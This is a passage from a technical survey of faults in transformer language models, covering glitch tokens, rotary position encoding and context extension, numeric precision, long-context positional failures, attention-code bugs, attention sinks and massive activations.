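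On average across eight open models, 99.44 per cent of the tokens GlitchHunter reported were real glitch tokens (its precision), but it found only 63.20 per cent of all glitch tokens (its recall). Recall ranged from 45 per cent on ChatGLM-6B to 80 per cent on Vicuna-13B.

Sampling probably explains part of the loss. If a group of 100 tokens contains three bad ones, a random sample of five misses all three about 86 per cent of the time, and the tool may then discard the whole group. The bad tokens it misses are therefore likely to be isolated, and a second run may miss them too.

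GlitchHunter's report lists known faults but doesn't show that the rest of the vocabulary is safe. On Llama 2 7B, it found about 1,494 of roughly 2,300 glitch tokens. If the developers blocked every token it reported, about 800 of the remaining 30,500 would still fail, or one in 38. GlitchHunter took 73 minutes on average, while testing the entire vocabulary took about six hours, a saving that hardly justifies the risk before a release. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) reports that developers seldom identify under-trained tokens and argues that embedding audits should be a standard part of evaluating a tokenizer.

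### Newer models and competing counts

Miyashita looks for anomalies without running the model at all. The method applies singular value decomposition to the output matrix, which breaks the matrix down into a set of perpendicular directions, each with a strength. A token's score is the sum over all directions k of the direction's strength S[k] times the size of the token's share in it:

WPS(v) = Σₖ S[k] · |U[v, k]|

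Geometrically, this score measures the size of the token's row, like Land and Bartolo's length indicator, but it uses the output matrix. Miyashita flags every token whose score is more than two standard deviations below the average. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, this gave 9,819 candidates, or 4.88 per cent of the vocabulary. They included reserved entries with no text, a dense group of Chinese gambling and lottery advertisements, and a glitch token that Chinese and Japanese users already knew about.

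The known token is an encouraging sign, but Miyashita did not measure precision or recall. The cut-off is also relative, so if the scores followed a bell curve, it would flag about 2.3 per cent of tokens in any model, however well trained. In Gemma 2 2B, the lowest-scoring tokens were mainly single ASCII characters and control characters, which Miyashita suspects are redundant entries rather than real glitch tokens.

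Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models, including several from 2026 (Qwen3.8-27B, two Gemma 4 models and GLM-4.7-Flash). They used the same three tasks as Li and colleagues, and between 11.86 and 19.50 per cent of tokens failed at least one. They cite only user forum posts for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, whose weights are not public. These posts show that odd outputs occur, but not how often.

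| Work | What counts | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Suspicious weights, and probability below 1 per cent in three repetition prompts | Usually 0.1 to 1 per cent |
| Li and colleagues | Failure to repeat, spell or count, in at least one model | 4.3 per cent |
| Miyashita | Unusually low score in the output matrix | 2.2 to 4.9 per cent |
| Tang and colleagues | Failure to repeat | 6.8 to 9.6 per cent |
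| Tang and colleagues | Failure to repeat, spell or count | 11.9 to 19.5 per cent |

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of that gap must come from different definitions, so the table doesn't show that the problem has grown. Even the repetition task is stricter in the later work. Tang and colleagues require an exact match, although Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a leading space even from normal tokens.

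Still, strict marking alone doesn't explain the broader count. Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models in more practical tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly and completing an identifier in code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7 per cent of the tokens.

### Rare or untrained?

Common tokens can fail, even though some rare ones have good embeddings. Asked to repeat the German word "wurden", Llama 2 13B wrote "werden", another form of the same verb. The model had surely seen both everyday words many times. Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens made up about 2 per cent or more of all tokens in three large datasets of instructions and conversations, which would be very odd if training had missed most of them. Llama 2 7B and 13B share a tokenizer, yet only about a third of their glitch tokens were the same. Many of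 these failures therefore probably come from weaknesses of the particular model rather than from barely trained embeddings.

Old spellings are harder to interpret. Gemma's vocabulary contains English words that few users will ever type, such as "myſelf", with the long s that printers used before the nineteenth century. Miyashita found that such words form the tightest cluster in Gemma 2 2B's output matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88, and concludes that the training data contained a lot of old printed English. But the gradient formula shows that untrained tokens also end up pointing in a similar direction, and Land and Bartolo found German words with the long s among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models. The cluster could therefore mean that these words were either very common or very rare in the training data.

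Prompting the model would help show whether the token was trained. If the model can repeat "myſelf" in several different contexts and explain what it means, the embedding carries information, however rare the word is. If it fails everywhere, training probably missed the token. Prompts can also mislead, because some markers occur only in a model's input, and the model may fail to repeat them even though they were trained. Land and Bartolo found one in a model called Jamba that was clearly trained but had a probability of about one in 100 million of appearing in the output. The only conclusive test is to count how often the token occurs in the training text, which few developers publish.

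More training on suitable text should help an under-trained token, but developers can also avoid using its embedding by splitting the string into other tokens. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that produce glitch tokens. This repaired 37 to 41 per cent of them but broke so many normal tokens that the total number of failures rose. Without the token "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure". GlitchPatch replaces each glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same text, without changing the tokenizer. It repaired 85.10 per cent of glitch tokens on average.

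### Sound tokens that fail in pairs

Every replacement token in GlitchPatch passed all three tasks on its own, but some sequences of them still failed, so the search also estimates how often neighbouring tokens fail together. When Tang and colleagues removed this estimate, the repair rate on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50 to 81.73 per cent.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied such failures directly in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*. Computers store many non-Latin characters as two to four bytes, and byte-pair encoding ignores the boundaries between characters. One token may therefore contain the first two bytes of a Hindi letter, while another contains the final byte of a character followed by a complete Chinese character. Each token is common enough beside its usual neighbours, but together they form a valid text of one Hindi letter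 and one Chinese character that the model has probably never seen.

To rule out under-training, the researchers ranked the tokens in each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and used only the better-trained half. They built as many as 100 unusual pairs for each of five models and asked the model for each pair in four prompts. A pair counted as a failure only if the model got it wrong in all four. For comparison, they built pairs of complete tokens with similar indicator values.

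| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Same text, split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column gives the failure rates when Jang and colleagues kept the text the same but split it between characters. The rate fell in four models, often steeply, even though the tokenizer would never produce this split and the model had more tokens to reproduce. The strangeness of the text therefore can't explain most of the failures in those models. The researchers could not explain why Command-R was an exception. Most of its pairs combined Hebrew and Korean, but the new split reduced failures on such pairs in Llama 3.1.

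A developer can test every token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 within hours or days, and could also test the roughly 71,000 possible pairs of incomplete tokens. But the full vocabulary allows about 16 billion ordered pairs, and far more sequences of three or more tokens. A clean scan of single tokens rules out the simplest faults in the embedding table but gives little evidence about how the tokens behave together.

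Jang and colleagues suggest removing incomplete tokens before training or preventing merges that cross character boundaries. Either change would eliminate the pairs they tested, but removing every partial character can leave the tokenizer unable to represent some text. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level tokenizer with fewer tokens than there are Unicode characters must either be unable to represent some text or allow the model to write invalid byte sequences.

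## Wrong or unfamiliar position information

A model can have a good embedding for every token in a text and still fail because its information about the tokens' positions is wrong or unfamiliar. The software may give a token the wrong position number. The number may be correct but larger than any in the training texts. Or the number may be correct and familiar, but the arithmetic is not precise enough to represent it exactly.

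### Absolute, relative and rotary encoding

Absolute encoding gives each position its own vector, which the model adds to the token's embedding. The original transformer built these vectors from waves of different lengths. *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for the even-numbered entries, where pos is the position and d is the number of entries in the embedding:

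PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

Relative encoding uses the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. In "The dog bit the man", "bit" comes one token after "dog" wherever the sentence appears in a document, and this distance usually matters more than the sentence's location.

Most current language models use rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. It obtains relative distances from absolute positions. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair (x, y) as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position m:

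(x cos mθ − y sin mθ, x sin mθ + y cos mθ)

*Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that turning an arrow doesn't change its length. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. If the query arrow is at position m and the key arrow is at position n, the rotation changes that angle by (m − n)θ, so the tokens' positions affect the score only through the distance between them.

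Suppose a query and a key both contain the pair (1, 0), and θ is 20 degrees. At positions 0 and 1, the arrows end up 20 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 20°, or about 0.940. At positions 1,000 and 1,001, they are still 20 degrees apart, so the dot product is the same.

Each pair turns at its own speed. With D entries in a key and the pairs numbered from 0, pair d turns by this many radians per token:

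θ_d = b^(−2d/D)

The base b is usually 10,000. Fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens, and slow pairs separate tokens that are far apart.

### The cache that set every distance to zero

In the BERT bug described earlier, the code gave the model wrong distances between tokens. Lightrun's *BertLMHeadModel (w/ relative position embedding) does not work correctly*, a copy of the original bug report, explains the cause. Without a cache, the whole text passed through the model at once, and the code calculated the distances correctly. With a cache, only the newest token passed through, so the code treated the text as one token long, calculated a single distance of 0, and used it for every earlier token as well. For the last of four tokens, the distances should have been 3, 2, 1 and 0, but all four were 0.

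The developer who reported the bug demonstrated it on a tiny untrained model, where the attention weights changed only in the third decimal place and the generated text stayed the same. A maintainer of the library then tried a trained BERT on one short sentence. The scores for the next token differed clearly with the cache on, and the proposed fix made them match again. The maintainer still called the bug "not a major issue", saying the result after softmax was always the same. But the probabilities must have changed, because softmax gives the same probabilities only if every score moves by the same amount, and the six reported scores fell by between 0.16 and 3.70. The most probable token may have stayed the same, but a test on one sentence is weak evidence that it would for others.

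Both features had tests. The commit message (the note accompanying a code change) in SemanticDiff's *Support various BERT relative position embeddings (2nd)* mentions tests for the different position encodings. The message for a later change, in SemanticDiff's *Add caching mechanism to BERT, RoBERTa*, mentions a test for caching and an adjustment of position numbers to the cached text. But the code calculated relative distances separately, and that calculation still ignored the cache. Few users would have used the two features together. According to MindNLP's *bert generation*, the documentation of a related library, absolute encoding is the default and the cache matters only when the model works as a decoder, which writes text token by token.

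A suitable test would have taken little effort. It runs the same text with and without the cache and compares the scores, so nobody has to judge whether the output is good. The maintainer agreed that the developers should have tested this. Position faults make up 11.6 per cent of the attention-specific faults in the survey by Jahan and colleagues.

The harm done by a wrong position index depends on the encoding. If a bug adds 100 to every position, exact rotary encoding gives the same attention scores as before, because the distances between tokens have not changed. Absolute encoding, however, gives every token a different position vector from the one it had before. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, found that models trained with learned absolute positions rely on them so heavily that they break down when the positions are shifted.

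### Angles that never occurred in training

A correct position can also cause trouble if it lies beyond the training length. Suppose that a model's keys have 128 entries, which makes 64 pairs, and that the base is 10,000. The fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a circle in about six tokens. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, call the number of tokens in a full turn the wavelength. For the slowest pair, number 63, it is:

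λ = 2π × 10,000^(126/128) ≈ 54,400 tokens

If no training text is longer than 4,096 tokens, this pair never turns by more than about 27 degrees during training. At position 32,768 it has turned by about 217 degrees.

The difference can reverse the pair's effect. If its query and key arrows point the same way before rotation, the pair's contribution to the attention score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them after rotation. In training, this cosine never falls below 0.89. For two tokens 32,768 positions apart it is −0.80, so a pair that always raised the score in training lowers it at that distance. Of the 64 pairs, 18 don't complete a full turn within 4,096 tokens.

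In theory, a relative encoding should work on texts longer than those in training, but rotary encoding doesn't, and Peng and colleagues suggest why. If a pair of dimensions never completes a full rotation during training, every token has a unique angle relative to the first one. The network can then use that angle as an absolute position, and longer texts contain absolute positions that never occurred in training.

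### Interpolation and what it costs

The simplest repair, position interpolation, scales the new positions down to fit the old range. To extend a model from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it divides every position by eight, so the slowest pair again turns by at most 27 degrees. But the fastest pair turns by only 7 degrees per token instead of 57, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. Peng and colleagues report that earlier models extended this way began to degrade when their context length was increased by a factor of more than about eight, even after fine-tuning.

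YaRN, their own method, treats pairs differently according to their speed. For Llama models, it leaves a pair alone if it makes more than 32 turns within the training length, slows it by the full factor if it makes less than one, and mixes the two treatments for pairs in between. In the example with 64 pairs, 21 stay unchanged, 18 slow down by the full factor and 25 by part of it. YaRN also multiplies the rotated queries and keys by 0.1 ln(s) + 1, where s is the extension factor. For s = 8 this is about 1.21, which makes every attention score about 46 per cent larger, so softmax gives more weight to the highest ones. Peng and colleagues fitted this formula to results from Llama models rather than deriving it.

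They extended LLaMA 7B's context window from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with four methods, fine-tuned each version for 400 steps, and measured how the extension affected performance on ordinary short questions. The NTK-aware method changes the base, and NTK-by-parts is YaRN without the larger attention scores. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

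| Method | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No extension | 51.0% | 35.7% |
| Position interpolation | 44.8% | 25.9% |
| NTK-aware | 47.4% | 27.7% |
| NTK-by-parts | 48.5% | 32.7% |
| YaRN | 48.1% | 30.0% |

Position interpolation reduced the model's MMLU score almost to the level of guessing. YaRN did better, but the score still fell by more than five points. The losses were smaller in the newer Llama 2 models. The 13B version scored 55.8 per cent on MMLU without extension, 52.8 after a 16-fold extension and 51.9 after a 32-fold one. Peng and colleagues call the losses in Llama 2 minimal and say some variation is expected because they fine-tuned on texts very unlike the original training data.

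A fixed extension factor also changes the angles in short texts, which matters when a server set up for long requests receives short ones. Dynamic scaling avoids this by increasing the factor only as the text outgrows the training length. However, each increase changes the rotation of every earlier key, so keys cached after rotation become wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore advise caching keys before rotation. A program that caches them after rotation will mix old and new angles in one text, and like the BERT bug, this may not cause a crash.

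### Positions rounded too coarsely

If the arithmetic is exact, rotary encoding depends only on the distance between tokens. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) points out that a model with fixed precision applies a rounded version of the rotation, which need not depend only on distance. Bfloat16 is especially coarse, with neighbouring values about 0.004 apart between 0.5 and 1.

In the earlier example with arrows 20 degrees apart, the exact dot product for any two neighbouring tokens is 0.9397. If the computer first rounds the turned coordinates to bfloat16, the result is 0.9414 for positions 0 and 1, 0.9411 for positions 1 and 2, and 0.9417 for positions 2 and 3. Rounding therefore makes the score depend slightly on where the tokens are in the text.

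Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, tested this on LLaMA-2-7B by adding the same number to every position in 50 texts of 4,096 tokens and comparing the attention weights for different shifts. In theory the attention weights should not change. They changed in bfloat16 but not in float32. A model with random parameters showed a much smaller effect in bfloat16, so training had made the problem worse.

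Most of the discrepancy came from attention to the first token. Without that token, the others kept their relative positions. The error in the first token's scores also grew as the text lengthened from 64 to 8,192 tokens, so a test on short texts would underestimate it.

To find out whether the rounding affects performance, Wang and colleagues trained versions of the model for texts of up to 128,000 tokens. They packed several documents into each training text and prevented attention between documents. For one version, they numbered the positions continuously through the whole text, and for another, they restarted the count at each document. Distances within a document are the same either way, so with exact arithmetic the choice shouldn't matter. Restarting the count gave consistently better results on RULER, a set of long-text tests. The researchers suspect that bfloat16 makes rotary encoding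 behave partly like an absolute encoding, but say this needs further research. Their result concerns training and doesn't show how often rounding causes a finished model to give a wrong answer.

Rounding can also affect reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) reports that aligning where the rotary calculation rounds its numbers stabilised this kind of training.

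Precision also limits how far developers can extend a model's context by raising the base. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) derives an upper limit on the base of 1/ε, where ε is the relative gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. In float32 the limit is about 8 million. The paper argues that above it, a model can't distinguish a position from the next one. This seems too strong, because although the slow pairs would lose that distinction first, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token whatever the base is.

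### Accuracy by position and length

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Liu and colleagues placed important information at different points in long inputs. Models retrieved it well from the beginning and the end but much less well from the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

Newer models vary widely in how much a problem's position affects their accuracy. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school maths problem from GSM8K either in the middle or at the end of a long input and filled the rest with other material. They tested nine models on 50 problems per condition. With the problem at the end and solved maths problems as filler, every model scored between 86 and 100 per cent. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved to the middle.

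| Model | Solved filler, 8K tokens | Solved filler, 32K | Solved filler, 64K | Unanswered filler, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 | not listed |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 | −76 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 | −56 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 | −26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | −36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 | −32 |
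| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 | −54 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −20 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems almost unaffected by position when the filler problems come with solutions, but it loses 32 points when they don't. A model that does well with one kind of filler may therefore do badly with another.

These figures probably measure whether a model can identify its task as well as whether it can read the middle of a text. In the first five models tested, 76 per cent of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22 per cent when it was at the end, so the models often seem to have solved the wrong problem.

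*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tried to separate the effects of position and length. With 20 documents in the input, accuracy depended on the position of the document with the answer and was highest when that document came first. When it stayed first, accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 30 documents. But a longer input may lower accuracy at other positions before it does so at the best one, and the paper leaves open whether position and length interact at larger sizes.

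Models don't always do worst in the middle of a long document. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long-text reading, found the usual drop in the middle for questions about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when they had to choose a missing sentence. The paper attributes the stronger middle results to shallow cues such as repeated words, and warns against treating them as evidence of good comprehension.

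### A fault or a limit of ability?

A sudden collapse at a particular length is a fault as defined here, because length is then a condition under which failures become much more frequent. A gradual decline is harder to classify, because a longer text contains more material that could mislead the model, so the task itself may be harder.

One way to test whether position caused a failure is to change only the position. Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle and added a second copy at the end. At 8K tokens, this brought all nine models to within four points of their normal accuracy, so the models could solve the problem and its position had caused the failures. At 64K, two of the four models retested recovered fully, but the other two stayed 10 and 12 points below their normal accuracy.

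Another way is to adjust the rotary angles and leave the text unchanged. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on NoLiMa, a test in which the model can't find the relevant passage just by matching words. The unmodified model's accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent at 4K tokens to 17.2 per cent at 32K. With the adjustment, it fell from 56.5 to 29.1 per cent. Position handling therefore partly caused the low scores at both lengths. But accuracy still roughly halved, so the adjustment did little to reduce the relative decline. The remaining decline could come from a limit of the model's ability or from a position fault that the method doesn't correct.

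Testing at short lengths can't settle the question, because the cause may not yet be active. With solved filler, MiMo-v2-Flash dropped 12 points at 8K, which was too little to distinguish from chance with 50 problems, but it dropped 88 points at 64K. Short tests can even favour the worse model. Peng and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 2 7B, one extended to 65,536 tokens and the other to 131,072. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

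| Length in tokens | Extended to 65,536 | Extended to 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 3.51 | 3.56 |
| 16,384 | 2.99 | 3.04 |
| 32,768 | 2.65 | 2.70 |
| 65,536 | 2.42 | 2.45 |
| 131,072 | above 10 | 2.37 |

The first version was slightly better at every length up to its limit but useless at twice that limit. Both versions were trained only on texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, so the longest training text didn't determine the length at which performance collapsed.

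Long tests also need a suitable task. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.0 per cent at 4K and 86.8 per cent at 32K on a test that asks for several stored values, but its NoLiMa score halved over the same range. Zhang and colleagues examined eleven widely used long-text benchmarks and found none that controlled position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks.

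## Faults in the attention computation

A model can have correct embeddings and positions and still combine them wrongly. A programmer can make a mistake at any stage of attention, from the projection into queries, keys and values to the cache and the kernel, and the program still runs normally with many of these mistakes.

### From projection to softmax

A model runs attention several times in parallel, in units known as heads, and each head uses its own slice of the query, key and value vectors. The number of heads times the slice length must equal the length of the full vector. If it doesn't, the program usually crashes. But a vector of 4,096 entries can hold 32 heads of 128 entries or 64 heads of 64, and code that uses the wrong pair of numbers still runs. It cuts every learned head in two and computes separate attention weights for each half. (The Diffusers bug, in which training adjusted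 add-ons to unused matrices, is also a projection fault.)

The next stage is the division by √dₖ. Suppose each key has 128 entries, so √dₖ is about 11.3, and two tokens' scores differ by 1 after the division. Softmax then weights them at odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. If a programmer forgets the division, the scores differ by 11.3 and the odds become about 82,000 to 1, so the lower-scoring token contributes almost nothing. A check for invalid values will not catch the mistake, because every number is still finite and the weights still add up to 1. A model trained from the start without the division may learn smaller matrices that compensate for it. The mistake is more dangerous in code that loads a model already trained with the division. Jahan and colleagues note in their survey of attention faults that the symptoms can resemble overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples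 instead of learning a general rule.

The mask has to act before softmax. Suppose a token has scores of 2 and 1 for two permitted tokens and 3 for a future token that the mask should hide.

| Token | Score | Weight if the mask comes first | Weight if softmax comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First permitted token | 2 | 0.731 | 0.245 |
| Second permitted token | 1 | 0.269 | 0.090 |
| Future token | 3 | 0 | 0 |
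| Total | | 1 | 0.335 |

The first token gets 2.7 times as much weight as the second in both the correct and the faulty version. But in the faulty version, softmax has already given 0.665 to the future token, and deleting that weight afterwards doesn't return it to the other tokens, so the output has the right direction but only a third of the right length.

The output's length also leaks information about a future token that the model is supposed to predict. If that token's score were 0 instead of 3, the total would be 0.910, and the length would change with it. During training, the network can learn to use this clue, which makes its predictions look better than they are. When the trained model generates text, there are no later tokens to hide from the newest one, so its total is always 1 and the clue disappears.

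Testers can catch this fault without judging the model's answers. They change the last word of a text and check that the results for all earlier words stay the same. They can also check that each token's weights add up to 1 if they first switch off dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some numbers to zero.

Masks must also hide the padding tokens that a program adds to shorter texts when it processes texts of different lengths together. According to Jahan and colleagues, a faulty mask can let information from one text in a batch appear in the output for another. Other masks are correct at first, but the program fails to update them as the text grows.

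Softmax can overflow. The largest number in float16 is 65,504, and e¹² is about 163,000, so a score of 12 produces infinity. Careful implementations prevent this by first subtracting the largest score from every score, which leaves the weights unchanged. A mask that hides every token in a row of the score matrix also causes an invalid result, because softmax then has no positive total to divide by.

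### Caches and kernels

A cache makes a new kind of mistake possible, because the result now depends on when the program updates it. In one nsa-pytorch bug, the program used the cache for attention before adding the current token's key and value. The fix swapped the two steps. If a model is spread over several GPUs, one GPU may update its part of the cache while another still reads old values.

In the survey, 65 per cent of the cache faults appeared while a model was generating text rather than during training. Training processes all the tokens of a text at once and does not need to reuse earlier results, so a test that only trains the model may never run the faulty code.

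FlashAttention, a widely used fast kernel, accepts only certain number formats, head sizes and masks, and some libraries switch to a slower kernel without notice if a request doesn't fit. This happened in vLLM, a program for serving models, when a model had heads of 72 entries. The switch delayed the answers but didn't make them wrong, so it counts as a failure here only if users need the answer by a certain time. A wrong choice of attention method is more serious. One default setting switched off relative attention, the main novelty of DeBERTa, and the model then behaved like its predecessor, BERT.

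### What 555 reported faults reveal

To find out how common such mistakes are, Jahan and colleagues searched GitHub, the Hugging Face forums and Stack Overflow for posts from 2021 to 2024 that contained words such as "attention" and "transformer". Of the 555 faults they kept, 52 per cent were specific to attention, 27.6 per cent fitted older catalogues of neural-network faults, and 20.4 per cent were ordinary programming mistakes. They sorted the attention-specific faults into seven categories.

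| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 25.0% | Mask applied after softmax |
| Projection and heads | 21.9% | Queries and keys of different lengths |
| Kernel selection and integration | 18.5% | Unsupported number format |
| Score computation | 13.0% | Missing division by √dₖ |
| Position encoding | 11.6% | Wrong distances when the cache is on |
| Key-value cache | 7.9% | One GPU reads old values |
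| Choice of attention variant | 2.1% | Relative attention off by default |

The paper also reports that the proportion of kernel faults rose from 18 per cent in 2021 to 42 per cent in 2024. These figures may show how the kernel faults were distributed over the years, in which case the rise could simply reflect wider use of these kernels. They can hardly be shares of each year's attention faults, because kernel faults made up only 18.5 per cent of attention faults over the whole period.

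The survey's main limitation is that it leaves out faults nobody has found, which could distort its figures considerably. Suppose that developers find nine in ten of the faults that cause a crash or an error message but only three in ten of the less visible ones (both figures are invented). Faults with such explicit symptoms would then make up 37 per cent of the true total, not the 63.8 per cent in the survey. The real detection rates can't be worked out from the survey, so it gives no estimate of how many faults are still hidden.

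The search terms also affect the figure of 52 per cent. A search for "attention" will find many attention faults, so the figure probably overstates their share of all faults in transformer software.

The researchers also derived four diagnostic rules. One is that if a token's attention weights don't add up to 1, the mask may be at fault. When a rule applied, it identified the right category in 87 to 93 per cent of cases, but each rule covered only 27 to 42 per cent of its category's faults. They tested the rules on the same faults they had derived them from, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

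### Planting faults to learn their traces

In their follow-up study, Jahan and colleagues created faults deliberately so that they knew the cause of each one. They borrowed this approach from mutation testing, in which developers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. They wrote 52 kinds of change, such as swapping queries with keys or reading the cache one position too far along, and applied them to seven small models, including BERT and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each altered model and a clean copy five times, with the same five random seeds. They included a fault in their benchmark only if the altered model differed from its clean copy in the expected direction all five times, which would happen by chance once in 32.

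This rule removed 357 of the 1,955 faults in encoders (models like BERT that read a whole text at once) and 961 of the 2,141 in decoders. The removed faults were real alterations but had no consistent effect on accuracy or prediction error, so they are closer to latent faults than those that remained. In decoders, faults in the score computation were the hardest to expose, and the researchers suspect that softmax absorbs part of the change.

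The benchmark has 5,556 labelled runs, half of them clean. The researchers used it to train DEFault++, a diagnostic tool that measures how each component behaves during fine-tuning, such as how much attention goes to padding and how much each matrix changes. The tool combines these measurements along the paths by which an error can travel from one component to the next, then predicts whether the run is faulty, which component is responsible, and why.

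DEFault++ detected faults with an F1 score of 0.826 on encoders and 0.909 on decoders. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. The best of four older tools scored 0.566 and 0.702. But half the runs in the benchmark were faulty, which is unlikely in practice. The decoder figures imply that DEFault++ raises a false alarm on about 9 per cent of clean runs. If one run in twenty were faulty, about 65 per cent of its alarms would be false.

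DEFault++ did less well on real faults. The researchers collected 20 bug reports and reproduced 11 of the bugs. DEFault++ detected eight, and identified the right component for all eight and the exact cause of four. It correctly identified the BERT cache bug as a position fault but gave the wrong cause. Of the three it missed, one crashed before the tool could take any measurements, one was in how a kernel checked the layout of data in memory, and one arose only while the model was generating text. The last is the most worrying, because DEFault++ monitors fine-tuning and can't track how the cache changes from token to token.

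The researchers also asked 21 people with experience of transformers to choose repairs for four real bugs. Each person saw two bugs with the tool's diagnosis and two without it. They chose the right repair in 83.3 per cent of cases with the diagnosis and 57.1 per cent without it. For three of the four bugs, the tool named the right component but the wrong cause, so knowing where to look seems to help even if the explanation is mistaken. However, the study included no bug for which the tool named the wrong component, so we don't know how badly that kind of error would mislead people.

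### Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention can also behave strangely when the code is correct. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured how much attention the last token of a text pays to the first, using 256 texts of 4,096 tokens. In all layers except the bottom two, the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention, however far away it was. A token that attracts attention out of proportion to its meaning is called an attention sink.

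Softmax provides a simple explanation. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the weights must add up to 1 even if no earlier token is relevant, so the unneeded attention has to go somewhere, and the first token is always available. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens. A head that gives the first token most of the weight therefore adds very little to the running total, which effectively switches the head off.

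Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention sinks are useful. Every attention step mixes information between tokens, and after dozens of steps their vectors could become too similar to tell apart. A sink lets a head skip the mixing. Sinks may also hold information about the whole input, according to recent work that *BOS Summary* (2026) mentions.

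*Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found attention sinks at the first token and also later in the text, at tokens with little meaning such as full stops, colons and line breaks.

Sinks occur together with a few very large numbers inside the model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a number in the vector holding a token's running total that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the typical size. In a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B had at most four among about 40,000 numbers. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. They always occurred in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly in the second layer and stayed almost constant until the thirtieth.

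Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether these numbers matter by changing them in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the computation run normally. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question sets.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
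| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The model therefore depends on these few numbers. But it works just as well when a fixed average replaces them, so it doesn't use them to represent anything about the particular text. They act as a bias, a constant the network adds whatever the input is.

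Normalisation helps to explain how a constant can attract attention. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries, of which one is 2,600, another is 1,500, and the rest are about 0.2. Root-mean-square normalisation divides every entry by about 47, so the two large entries become about 55 and 32, and the others shrink to about 0.004. The resulting vector is almost the same whatever the token was, so its key is almost constant too, and the model can learn queries that match it. An injected bit flip did the same damage in the earlier example, but here the model has learned to produce it at a token whose own meaning can be lost with little harm.

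### Single weights that hold up a model

A few weights in the feed-forward layers seem to produce these large numbers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Most known examples are in the down-projection, the step where Huang and colleagues also found bit flips most harmful.

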